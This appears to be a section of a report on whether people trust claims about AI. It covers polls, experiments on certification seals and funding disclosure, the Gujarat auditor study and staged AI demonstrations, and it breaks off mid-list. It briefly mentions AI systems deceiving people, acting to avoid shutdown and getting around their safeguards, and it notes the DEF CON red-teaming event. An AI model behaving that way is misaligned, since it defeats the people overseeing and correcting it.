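A sizeable minority of people trust none of the options that surveys offer them. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that university researchers were the most trusted source of guidance on AI safety, but one person in five trusted no one. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked another 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". The researchers plausibly treat this answer as having no opinion, but some respondents may have meant it literally.

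### What people accept as fact

None of those questions covers what would make someone believe a particular statement. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, came closer. In July and August 2026 it asked 1,036 US adults how likely they were to consider information factual if it had each of several characteristics. The table shows selected results from its *State of the Facts 2026* (2026).

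| Characteristic of the information | Extremely or very likely | Moderately likely | Not too or not at all likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based in data | 60% | 29% | 10% |
| Verified by scientists | 49% | 35% | 16% |
| Verified by an academic institution | 39% | 41% | 18% |
| They have seen a photograph or video of it | 29% | 44% | 26% |
| Verified by federal agencies | 19% | 44% | 35% |
| Verified by the media | 17% | 39% | 42% |
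| Verified by a business | 13% | 44% | 42% |
| Verified by an AI bot or agent | 9% | 24% | 66% |

If people judge AI claims as they judge information in general, a lab would gain more from a scientist's confirmation than from a video of its model at work, and more from the video than from its own assurance. The low figure for AI agents is awkward for an industry that increasingly uses models to test other models. The top row is harder to interpret because a lab's chart of benchmark scores is also "based in data", even if the lab chose the benchmarks. People may therefore trust a company's numbers more than its word. But 71% said it was extremely or very important that information explain how it was gathered.

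The share of people very likely to accept what scientists have verified also fell, from 63% in 2020 to 49% in 2026. An evaluator that relies on the reputation of science therefore has less public trust to draw on than it would have had in 2020.

### Low trust in federal information and what it means for government testing

Only slightly more people trust a federal agency to verify AI systems than trust a business to do it. A favourable report from CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, might therefore do little more to persuade the public than the developer's own announcement.

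The average also hides a reversal between the parties. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in what federal agencies tell them about the government rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%, according to AP-NORC. Confidence in the government to regulate AI moved the same way. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that the share of Democrats with little or no such confidence rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. If these shifts follow the party in power, a federal tester will become less trusted by supporters of the party leaving office each time the presidency changes parties, however good its tests are.

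Americans still want the government involved. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and about two-thirds of each party would authorise the federal AI testing office. Verasight found that 81% would let the federal government block the release of a system that poses a risk. People can want the government to have the power to stop a company and still doubt what the government publishes. These answers best fit an arrangement in which the law requires the test, and scientists outside government run it and publish their methods along with the result. AP-NORC didn't ask about AI testing, though, and people may view a technical office differently from the agencies that report on inflation or immigration.

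### Familiarity has risen and attitudes have soured

So far, Americans have grown more suspicious of AI as they have become more familiar with it, though some people in the industry expect familiarity to have the opposite effect. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Pew found that chatbot use grew from 33% of adults to 49% over the same period. Yet the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup. The trend may extend well beyond America. The University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, a summary of the results, reports that people had become less trusting and more worried than in a survey taken before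 the release of ChatGPT.

It is tempting to conclude that the more people see of AI, the less they like it. The timing doesn't fit well. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, give yearly figures for both trends:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard or read "a lot" about AI | 26% | 33% | 40% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% |

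Awareness rose by seven points every year. Concern jumped once, in the year after ChatGPT appeared, and then stayed level. If familiarity alone produced concern, concern should have kept rising with awareness.

Comparisons between groups conflict on whether familiarity with AI builds trust. Morning Consult found that daily users would trust an AI company's chief executive over their member of Congress on AI regulation, by 44% to 34%, while the public as a whole preferred Congress by 34% to 26%. That could mean that using AI builds trust, or that people who already like AI use it more. But adults under 30 hear more about AI than older people do and are also gloomier about its effect on society. Other changes could have soured opinion on their own. For example, Gallup found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% in a year. Separating these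 causes would take a study that followed the same people over time, or one that gave some people access to AI at random.

Not every survey shows the public souring on AI. Fathom found that excitement about AI rose from 32% to 36% between 2024 and 2025, while concern rose slightly more slowly, from 30% to 33%.

Gallup's respondents rated AI's abilities more highly in 2026 than in 2023, but their opinion of its effect on society hardly changed. The share who said AI performs worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. The share who thought AI did more harm than good went from 40% to 39%. This is the most useful comparison for a lab that hopes to win trust by proving what its models can do.

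### Does the public think AI is exaggerated?

Hardly any pollsters ask whether AI companies overstate what their systems can do, and polls outside the US that ask this are even harder to find. Pew came closest in its 2025 survey, when it asked whether people make AI out to be a bigger or smaller deal than it is. Eileen Yam, one of the researchers, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that 36% of the public think people describe AI about right, another 36% think they understate it, and only 21% think they exaggerate it. The view that AI is mostly hype, though common among the industry's critics, therefore seems to be a minority one. But the question was about AI's importance, and someone who expects AI to destroy jobs could call it underrated without believing any of the companies' launch announcements.

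Indirect evidence also suggests that the public takes AI's abilities fairly seriously. In Anthropic's survey, 75% thought AI was at least as good as people at research. The figure for service and support was 44%, the lowest among 14 workplace tasks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. But most Americans told YouGov (2026) that companies were investing too much in AI, which may reflect doubts about what it can do, or simply dislike of it.

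Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge with 16 questions about what AI can and can't already do. Most knew that it can recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down. The highest scorers were the most wary, with 71% opposed to developing expert-level AI under current conditions, compared with 45% of the lowest scorers. The lowest scorers were also the most willing to let technology companies decide. High scorers were older and better educated, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the results give labs little reason to hope that people would be more trusting if they had a more accurate picture of AI's abilities.

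### Limits of the polls

People may support a test and still not believe its result. Of these surveys, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) comes closest to measuring whether people would believe one. In it, 74% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if an independent third party had assured it. That was the lowest figure for any of the eight safeguards listed. The other seven, such as monitoring for accuracy, a right to opt out and clear accountability when something goes wrong, scored between 82% and 86%. Respondents were predicting their own reaction to an imaginary system, and only experiments that show people real or realistic labels can test such predictions.

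The pollsters also left "independent" undefined, so respondents could picture any expert they liked, probably a professor with no stake in the result. None of the pollsters asked about METR, Epoch AI or any other private evaluator by name, and none asked whether experts still count as independent if the lab pays them or chooses which model they test. The 72% who wanted independent experts to run safety tests were endorsing an ideal that real evaluators may not meet.

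Almost all the poll questions concern safety. People who want outsiders to look for dangers may not care who confirms that a model proved a theorem or wrote a working program. They may also believe bad news more readily than good. The polls can't show whether experts would keep their lead on capability claims, although AP-NORC's figures on scientists and businesses make it likely that they would.

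Finally, many of the surveys' sponsors have an interest in the results. Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of a scheme in which the government authorises private bodies to verify AI systems, and 17% a negative one. Fathom devised the scheme and is trying to get it adopted. Fathom's *New Poll* acknowledges that standard polling "tends to surface easy agreement on abstract principles". When a later survey, reported in Fathom's *AI Governance*, made the trade-offs explicit, the public split over whether companies should have to verify that a product is safe for children before launch or could release it sooner and monitor it.

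Poll findings, like evaluators' findings, are more credible when the sponsor would rather not have them. KPMG sells assurance, but third-party assurance came last in a survey that carries its name, though a university team designed the study and analysed the data. Anthropic published a poll in which AI companies were the least trusted of the institutions covered. Independent experts came out far ahead in the same poll. That result suits Anthropic, which was already calling for mandatory independent testing, but Gallup, Fathom and Morning Consult also found independent experts in front.

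## Experiments on seals, funding disclosure and auditor pay

In a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, most people said outside assurance would make them trust an AI system more. Psychologists have tested whether it does by showing a seal to some people and not to others, and medical researchers have done much the same with statements about who funded a drug trial. Both kinds of experiment measure only whether people believe a check. The best evidence on whether a check deserves belief comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed who paid the auditors and then measured the pollution again.

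### Seals on AI systems

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 Swiss adults who matched the population in age and gender. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison), and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each system. They then rated the same two systems again, imagining that both had earned the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss seal based on an outside audit against 35 criteria. With the seal, average trust in the low-stakes system rose from 67 to 73. Trust in the high-stakes system rose from 49 to 58, which was still lower than trust in the low-stakes system without the seal.

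The true effect is probably smaller, because no comparison group gave a second rating without seeing the seal. People who answer the same question before and after seeing a seal can easily guess what the researchers expect.

Random assignment reduces this problem, and *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that used it. The first two featured MyJob, a fictional system that decides which job applicants get an interview. Among 128 people recruited through social media, a seal raised belief in the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. Among another 232, a simple seal raised it by 2.06 points, and a seal that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.63. The third experiment had 846 participants, chosen to represent the UK population, and some of them saw the same detailed seal on MyJob. It raised belief in the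 system's competence by about 0.8 points, less than a third of the gain in the second experiment. This figure is safer because the earlier samples consisted mostly of young graduates living in Germany.

A gain of 0.8 points is still substantial, but the wording may have contributed to it. The third experiment told people that a panel of experts had verified MyJob against criteria for trustworthy AI, and then asked them how trustworthy MyJob was.

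De Almeida's team also found that people who had seen a certified system placed less trust in the competence of an uncertified one. If that holds outside the experiment, an AI company that refuses outside testing could lose credibility once its rivals accept such testing. But the experiment included a notice that the second system had not received a seal. Real products carry no such notice, and the disclosure games of Jin and colleagues showed that people often overlook what a seller leaves out.

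Another pre-registered online study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found that seals mostly left people's trust in an AI system unchanged, though trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. This suggests that a seal's effect depends on its issuer's reputation, and that a seal from an unknown issuer would add little trust. This is a problem for METR and Epoch AI, which are well known in the field but hardly known outside it.

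Research on online shopping has a similar history. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) recount in *Bridging the Communication Gap* that one group of researchers first found that labels did not increase trust in shopping sites, then years later reported that they worked well. One proposed explanation is a "trust tipping point", where a seal helps a moderately trustworthy product but does little for one that people already trust or firmly distrust.

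### A proof that investors hardly noticed

The most informative null result concerns formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property for every possible input. A test covers only the inputs someone tried. For an automated investment adviser, or robo-adviser, the property might be that a cautious customer always gets a low-risk portfolio, whatever else she enters.

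Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four advisers. Three were versions of a program called FinBot. The first came with no information about its quality, the second had a certificate from TÜV, the German inspection body best known for checking cars, and the third had a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. The fourth adviser was human. Participants said how much they would invest, then answered questions about trust.

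| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment | Share investing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 | 5.4% |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 | 6.2% |
| FinBot, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 | 7.5% |
| Human adviser | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.1% |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly between the three versions of FinBot, although the paper's title raises the possibility that verification was "decisive" for investment. The median investment does rise by €15,000, but people tended to type round numbers such as 50,000 or 80,000, so a few of them switching from one round number to another can move the median a long way. The means differ by only about €4,300, while individual answers had a standard deviation of more than €31,000. The verified adviser also had the largest share of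 people who invested nothing.

If verification can change what people do without changing what they say, a lab might gain customers from outside checks while its poll numbers stay flat. Tausch and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. First, trust is only one influence on a decision, along with others such as a person's confidence in her own ability. In their data, trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in investment. Second, a seal may influence people without their noticing, in which case a questionnaire would miss the effect. There is also a simpler possibility. Proof that the adviser can't ignore a customer's preferences removes one particular risk, so the customer can sensibly hand over more money without thinking better of the adviser in general.

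This experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, or show that there is anything to explain. The money was imaginary, so the "behaviour" it measured was another stated attitude. The team plans a new version with incentives.

The proof clearly changed only one measure, how well people felt they understood FinBot, which rose from 2.95 to 3.30 on a five-point scale. This is slightly worrying, because the researchers had explained formal verification only briefly and the proof can't have taught participants much about how FinBot worked.

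Differences in wording may explain why a seal helped MyJob so much and FinBot so little. Tausch and colleagues warned the certified group that a certificate did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly, and warned the verified group that a proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. The description of MyJob's seal in the third experiment carried no such warning. The tipping point seems a weaker explanation, because trust in FinBot began near the middle of the scale, where, according to the theory, a seal should help most. If the warnings cancelled the effect, then an evaluator who states what a test leaves out will persuade fewer people than one who stays vague. A simple experiment showing the same seal with and without its warning would settle the matter.

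### Results count for more than certificates

At the end of the robo-adviser experiment, half the participants learned that their adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. On a seven-point scale, the successful advisers scored 4.91 for dependability and the unsuccessful ones 3.42. Trust differed by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect in this kind of research, even though the researchers had told everyone that the market was partly responsible for the returns. Participants gave this one noisy outcome far more weight than a proof, which they almost ignored.

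A later experiment let people use the system before judging it. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of that research, describes 644 people working with an AI system that identified bacterial infestations. A certificate raised their average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 before they started, but once they had used the system, its reliability mattered far more than the certificate. People felt more let down by an unreliable system if it had a certificate, which indirectly reduced their trust, though the certificate also helped them follow the system's advice when it was correct. The summary comes from a firm that sells advice on AI governance, so the exact figures should be read with some caution, but the pattern matches the robo-adviser study.

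So a seal on a coding assistant that people use daily probably matters for a few days at most, and one that overstates what the assistant can do may do harm. Seals should matter for longer where customers never find out whether the claim was true. For example, few people will ever learn from experience whether a model can help make a weapon.

Most of these experiments also concern qualities other than capability. The Digital Trust Label covers security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. When Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people before the survey, several wanted the label to include a measure of performance, and one wanted it to show whether the AI was right 99% of the time or only 80%. Some feared that a seal without such figures could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

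Fischer and colleagues showed 16 practitioners, most of whom worked in IT, labels that graded image-recognition models on properties such as accuracy and power consumption. The labels resembled the European Union's energy labels for washing machines, and the interviewees liked being able to compare models at a glance. Asked who should issue the grades, they most often favoured an unbiased third party, but struggled to name one. Nearly half worried about subjectivity, for example that someone could bribe the issuer or trick the system, which one said had happened with organic food. Another would rather test the models himself. Sixteen volunteers, five of whom had already worked with the researchers, can't represent customers in general. But they had some technical knowledge, and they raised the issuer's independence without drawing on a theory of capture.

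### Who paid for the study

Medicine has longer experience with good evidence from interested parties. Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, and journals require authors to disclose this funding. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) tested how American doctors use that information. According to Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?*, they sent summaries of trials of three invented drugs to 503 internal medicine specialists, and 269 took part.

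The researchers randomly varied the trial's rigour and its funding statement. They made the rigour high, medium or low by changing features such as the sample size, the length of follow-up and whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. The funding statement either named a drug company, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or was missing. The doctors then rated how rigorous the trial was, how confident they were in its results and how willing they would be to prescribe the drug.

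Rigour had a larger effect than funding disclosure. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about three times as high after a rigorous trial as after a middling one. Disclosing industry funding lowered those odds by about a third compared with no funding statement. The difference between industry and government funding was larger. BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012) reported that doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one with the same methods.

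Two later European trials found no such discount. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave each of 354 French general practitioners one of 75 real summaries of company-funded trials, with the funding statement removed or added. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, wrote four versions of an invented antipsychotic trial, with or without industry funding and with a favourable or unfavourable result, and 395 Dutch psychiatrists completed the survey.

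| Trial | Participants | Told that the study was about funding? | Effect of disclosing industry funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 269 US internists | Yes | Half as willing to prescribe as after NIH funding |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | 354 French general practitioners | No | Confidence 0.2 points higher out of 10; 0.4 lower if the summary also listed the authors' conflicts of interest (neither significant) |
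| Tijdink and colleagues | 395 Dutch psychiatrists | No | Credibility 4.64 out of 10, against 4.76 without the disclosure (not significant) |

The French trial could detect only a large effect, and its margin of error includes a drop of more than a point. The Dutch trial is harder to dismiss because its data are difficult to reconcile with a drop of more than half a point.

The third column may explain much of the disagreement. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) noted that the American doctors knew the trials were invented and that the researchers wanted to see how funding disclosures affected their reading. The Europeans thought they were just assessing a piece of research. Psychiatrists in the Netherlands gave an average score of 8 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence study results, but those who agreed most strongly were no more critical of the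 company-funded summary. People may know that funding can bias research but not apply this knowledge until something reminds them of it. Nationality, specialty and the difference between real and invented trials could also have contributed.

If that reading is right, the effect of disclosure in AI depends on the audience. People who follow the public argument about whether labs exaggerate are often reminded to be skeptical, and will probably discount a lab-funded result as the American internists did. Readers who see a benchmark chart in a news story, with the funder named in a footnote, are more like the Dutch psychiatrists and may not discount the result at all.

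The psychiatrists did find the favourable result less credible, rating it 4.29 points against 5.10 for the unfavourable one, perhaps because they knew that disappointing trials often go unpublished. But the gap was the same whether or not a company had funded the trial. The reasoning in the suspect-evaluator example implies that a favourable result should lose the most credibility when its source profits from it, and that an unfavourable result from the same source should gain credibility.

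### Is a flat discount for funding reasonable?

Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the American doctors downgraded industry-funded research about equally whether the study was of high or low quality. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the journal that published the experiment, objected that readers should judge a trial by its design, not its sponsor.

Whether he was right depends on how company funding biases results. If companies get good results by running sloppy trials, a rigorous design removes most of the problem, and a doctor who still applies the full discount undervalues good evidence. If they run several sound trials and publish the best, rigour in the published trial doesn't correct the bias, and the discount is fair. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues recount that industry documents released in litigation show companies selectively reporting favourable results, so the doctors'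 caution had some basis.

AI evaluations invite both suspicions. A held-out test run by outsiders resolves the first, but only a full list of the evaluations the lab commissioned, with their results, resolves the second. A reader could reasonably drop most of her skepticism about the results if both conditions are met, but keep much of it if only one is.

Companies that hope to repair their credibility by working with respectable partners may gain little from it. John Besley and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, asked people to judge hypothetical health research collaborations between different organisations. People saw the research as less legitimate when a company was involved, and adding partners from outside industry did little to change this. In a 2019 follow-up, the team found that announcing procedures to control the conflict of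 interest also had little effect on how fair people thought the research was.

That is discouraging for AI labs, because some company involvement is hard to avoid. An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model needs the lab to provide it. If the public reacts as Besley's participants did, adding a university's name to a joint report will not offset the distrust created by the lab's name. A test that the evaluator designs, pays for and publishes alone, on a model anyone can use, should earn more trust.

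These findings may not fully apply to AI. Doctors are trained to read trials, which is presumably why rigour moved them so much. Most people can't tell a strict AI benchmark from a lenient one, so they may rely more on the funder's name. However, industry fared worst in the comparison with the NIH, and AI evaluation has no government body of similar standing, given the low trust in federal agencies that AP-NORC found. Besley's participants were also judging whether research was fair, which is not quite the same as judging whether a finding is true. Finally, a customer can try a chatbot in five minutes, while a doctor can't try a new drug on herself before prescribing it, so the medical results should apply best to claims that ordinary users can't test.

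### Gujarat: changing who pays the auditor

Experiments on seals and funding disclosure do not establish whether the check behind a seal was done honestly. A seal could raise trust by 10 points even if the readings behind it were invented.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied auditors' conflict of interest in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. State rules required certain polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit by a private firm, which measured emissions and sent its findings to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

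Working with the regulator, the economists ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the others they changed several things together:

1. The economists assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements and didn't depend on the result.
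3. Technical staff from engineering colleges made back-checks, meaning that they returned to a random selection of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements. Auditors knew that this could happen.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The team also repeated measurements at plants under the usual arrangement, which showed how inaccurate ordinary audits were. At the end, it measured pollution at both groups of plants.

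Ordinary audits failed to report most violations. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but 59% did. Their readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

The odds form of Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how much a favourable report should have changed the view of someone relying on an audit. Before seeing any report, she should have given a plant a 41% chance of meeting the particulate limit. Even if every clean plant passed, more than half of the plants that passed were violators, so a pass should have raised her estimate only to about 44%. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.1, compared with 1.6 for the lab's own announcement in the earlier example. If the 80% fall in false passes applied equally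 to particulates, a pass under the new arrangement would have had a ratio of nearly 6 and raised her estimate to about 80%.

Some auditing firms worked for plants in both groups during the same period, and they reported more truthfully under the new terms than under the old. Capture may therefore not be a fixed trait of an evaluator. A doubter who learns that an AI evaluator has been candid about one company still has reason to ask who chose it and who paid it for the next job.

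Plants with the reformed audits also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. They faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure.

### What Gujarat can teach about AI audits

Neighbours of the Gujarat plants might well have trusted a certificate, as people trusted MyJob's, and they would have been wrong more often than right. An AI industry that adopted persuasive seals before it had honest auditors could produce the same outcome on a larger scale. The robo-adviser experiment suggests that people may also ignore a check that is as good as a proof. An evaluator has to make its checks honest and also get people to trust them, and success with one is no evidence of success with the other.

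The economists changed assignment, payment and checking together, so their main comparison can't show which change produced the results, or whether copying only the cheapest one would work. Random assignment without back-checks would stop plants from choosing lenient auditors, but auditors could still save money by inventing readings. Back-checks alone would make lying riskier, but auditors would still have a reason to lie.

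Measurements of AI are in some respects easier to repeat than measurements of factory smoke, because a second team can give the same model the same tasks, while a chimney's emissions change from week to week. But the second team needs the same version of the model, the same tools and the same computing budget, and a lab can withhold any of them. Random assignment was practical in Gujarat because many auditors there did fairly standard work, whereas only a handful of organisations can test the most capable AI models, and they specialise in different abilities.

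The likely error also differs in direction, because a factory always wants a low reading, whereas an AI lab wants low scores only on tests of dangerous skills. The analogy is therefore closest for those tests, where a captured evaluator might report results just under the lab's own threshold. On tests of commercial abilities, a back-checker should look for scores clustered just above the figure the lab has advertised.

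Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on auditors of AI companies. The recent experiments test seals on imaginary products or on systems that the researchers control, and none randomly changes how a real AI auditor is chosen or paid. One obstacle is the small number of companies. An experiment on the six that have agreed to hire outside auditors would compare two groups of three, and could detect only a very large effect. Researchers could get round this by randomising within each company. Each company would submit many claims, a second evaluator would retest a random selection of them, and the first evaluator would not know which ones until it had filed its report. Several proposals would go further and change who pays AI auditors, but the evidence for them so far comes largely from other industries.

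## Public demonstrations and open houses

A demonstration lets an audience watch a system at work instead of relying on an auditor's report, but the people who stage it usually know how it will end. In 1988 the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished an experiment, whose outcome is open even to those running it, from a display, whose outcome they have rehearsed. A school chemistry lesson is a legitimate display. Displays mislead when the audience takes them for experiments and thinks it has seen a claim survive a real risk of failure.

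### The train crash at Old Dalby

Collins took his main case from the nuclear industry. In the early 1980s Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by train in steel containers called flasks. The board had tested half-size and quarter-size models, but critics asked whether a real flask would behave the same way, according to The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train* (1984). So on 17 July 1984, at Old Dalby in Leicestershire, the board ran an empty train into a full-size flask at 100 miles an hour, in front of two stands of guests. The impact wrecked the locomotive, but the flask lost almost none of its internal pressure. Sir Walter Marshall, the board's chairman, said in the board's own film of the event that if this didn't persuade the doubters, "they're not going to be convinced by anything" (quoted in Collins and Pinch, *Crash!*,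 2002).

The Central Electricity Generating Board was open about the crash being a display, telling its guests in *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984) that it had arranged the crash "to demonstrate its confidence" in transporting the fuel. The technical notes predicted the course of the collision to fractions of a second and reported that the flask had stayed sealed in every model test. A second locomotive stood by in case the first broke down, and magnets in the track could brake the train if it was running too slowly. Tso, Vince and Young (2007) point out in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* that the organisers knew everything had to work first time.

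Four months earlier, the board had dropped the same flask nine metres onto a hard surface, as international rules required. Tso and colleagues give the peak force in such a drop as 75 meganewtons, against 29 in the train crash. The board had told guests in its notes to expect only about half the force of the drop. Hundreds of millions of television viewers watched the gentler of the two tests, and a flask that would have failed the drop might still have survived the train crash.

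The crash still answered the critics' question about models and real flasks, and gave real evidence to anyone who distrusted the board's calculations. But Discover magazine reports that earlier public tests had left people unconvinced, and by the time of this one at least one objector had a different complaint. He asked what use a safe journey was if radioactive material then leaked into the sea at Sellafield, the plant where the fuel was going.

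Collins and Pinch compare the flask demonstration with a crash test whose outcome wasn't known in advance. In December 1984, American government engineers crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 in the California desert to test a jet fuel meant to prevent fireballs. The plane hit the ground askew and burned for more than an hour. Television viewers saw a failure, while supporters of the fuel argued that the crash had been harsher than planned and that passengers might still have escaped. Lay audiences can misread an experiment as easily as a display because they don't know which conditions mattered.

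### Who controlled the famous AI demonstrations

AI companies have given up very different amounts of control when they put a system in front of the public.

| Demonstration | Who supplied the challenge | What the company controlled | Failures the audience saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov, 1997 | The world chess champion | The program, which IBM could adjust between games, and its logs | 1 loss in 6 games |
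| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | A leading Go player | The program and its hardware | 1 loss in 5 games |
| OpenAI Five's public games, 2019 | Any team that signed up | A restricted version of the game | 42 losses in 7,257 games |
| Google's Gemini video, 2023 | Google | The tasks, the prompts and the editing | None |

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in New York. Anyone could replay the moves, so the dispute was about whether the machine had chosen them without human help. In the second game, it passed up a chance to win pawns and chose a quiet strategic move that struck Kasparov as too human. He asked for the logs, but IBM refused to release them during the match. It published them later, but declined a rematch and retired the machine. Kasparov changed his mind about the match only when he reanalyzed the games for his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, using modern programs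 that play better than Deep Blue on an ordinary laptop. IBM could have avoided most of the dispute by depositing the logs with a neutral party after each game.

DeepMind took a bigger risk in Seoul. Lee had expected to win easily, and the company streamed all five games live. AlphaGo won all but the fourth, in which its play collapsed after an unexpected move by Lee. The loss helped DeepMind's credibility in one way, since nobody could suspect the company of choosing which games to show. But five games is a small sample, and four wins are consistent with a true winning rate against Lee anywhere from about 38% to 96%. Less than a year later, a new version played top professionals online under a pseudonym and won all 60 games. This was better evidence, but it drew a much smaller audience.

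In April 2019, OpenAI's system OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at the team video game Dota 2. Days later, OpenAI let the public play against it for a long weekend, giving up control over who its opponents were. The system won 99.4% of its competitive games, but the 29 teams that beat it found weaknesses the champions had missed. OpenAI still set the rules and allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, so the result was evidence of skill at a more limited game than the one people normally play.

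A video Google released with its Gemini models in December 2023 seemed to show a person drawing and making hand gestures while the model commented aloud in real time. Bloomberg then reported that Google had used still images and written prompts. For rock, paper, scissors, Google had shown the model pictures of all three gestures and added a hint that this was a game. Google disclosed in the video's description that it had reduced delays and shortened answers, and it published the prompts in a separate post. The answers came from the model, but viewers who took the video for a live conversation came away believing that Gemini could follow events as they happened, which the video didn't test.

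### What labs offer now

Companies sometimes demonstrate their systems to officials in private. Constantin (2026) reports in *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to brief the Trump administration in July 2026 on the company's most powerful model and to press for its speedy approval. The two main exhibits were the model's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry and teams of cooperating AI agents. Outside mathematicians had already verified the disproof, so officials didn't need a briefing to believe it. They had less evidence about the agents, since a short meeting can show only what the company selects. Constantin also lists the model's record of getting around its safeguards as a subject of the briefing. Officials could give that more weight, because a company seeking approval has little reason to invent it.

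At community nights, users show one another what they have built with a lab's models. The presenters usually don't work for the lab, which is an advantage over a launch event. However, they are mostly enthusiasts, and few people volunteer to present a project that failed.

The most open demonstration is general release. OpenAI made ChatGPT available to everyone in November 2022, a release that *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as blurring the lines between "product launch, public beta, media spectacle, and cultural script". People who had only read about AI could now try it on their own work and ask it whatever they chose, which a rehearsed display doesn't allow. But general release doesn't produce a success rate, because users post the astonishing and ridiculous answers and nobody counts the ordinary ones. The free version that most people try may also be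 much weaker than the model in the company's announcement. And general release provides no evidence for claims about models that a lab keeps to itself.

An open house could fill part of that gap. There appears to be no public record of one at which visitors brought their own tasks to a leading lab, an outsider chose among them and the lab published the failures. Detailed proposals for such an event are also hard to find. The nearest precedent was at the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas in August 2023, where more than 2,200 people tried to make models from eight companies misbehave. The organisers later published an analysis of the conversations. Because participants were looking for failures, the results can't show how often a model succeeds at ordinary work.

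### An open house that could inform a doubter

To count as an experiment in Collins's sense, an open house has to put the lab's claim at risk. The following rules would do that:

1. Before the event, the lab publishes its claim as a number, along with the model version, the tools, the time limit and the cost allowed for each task.
2. Visitors bring tasks that the lab has never seen, each with a rule for deciding whether an answer succeeds.
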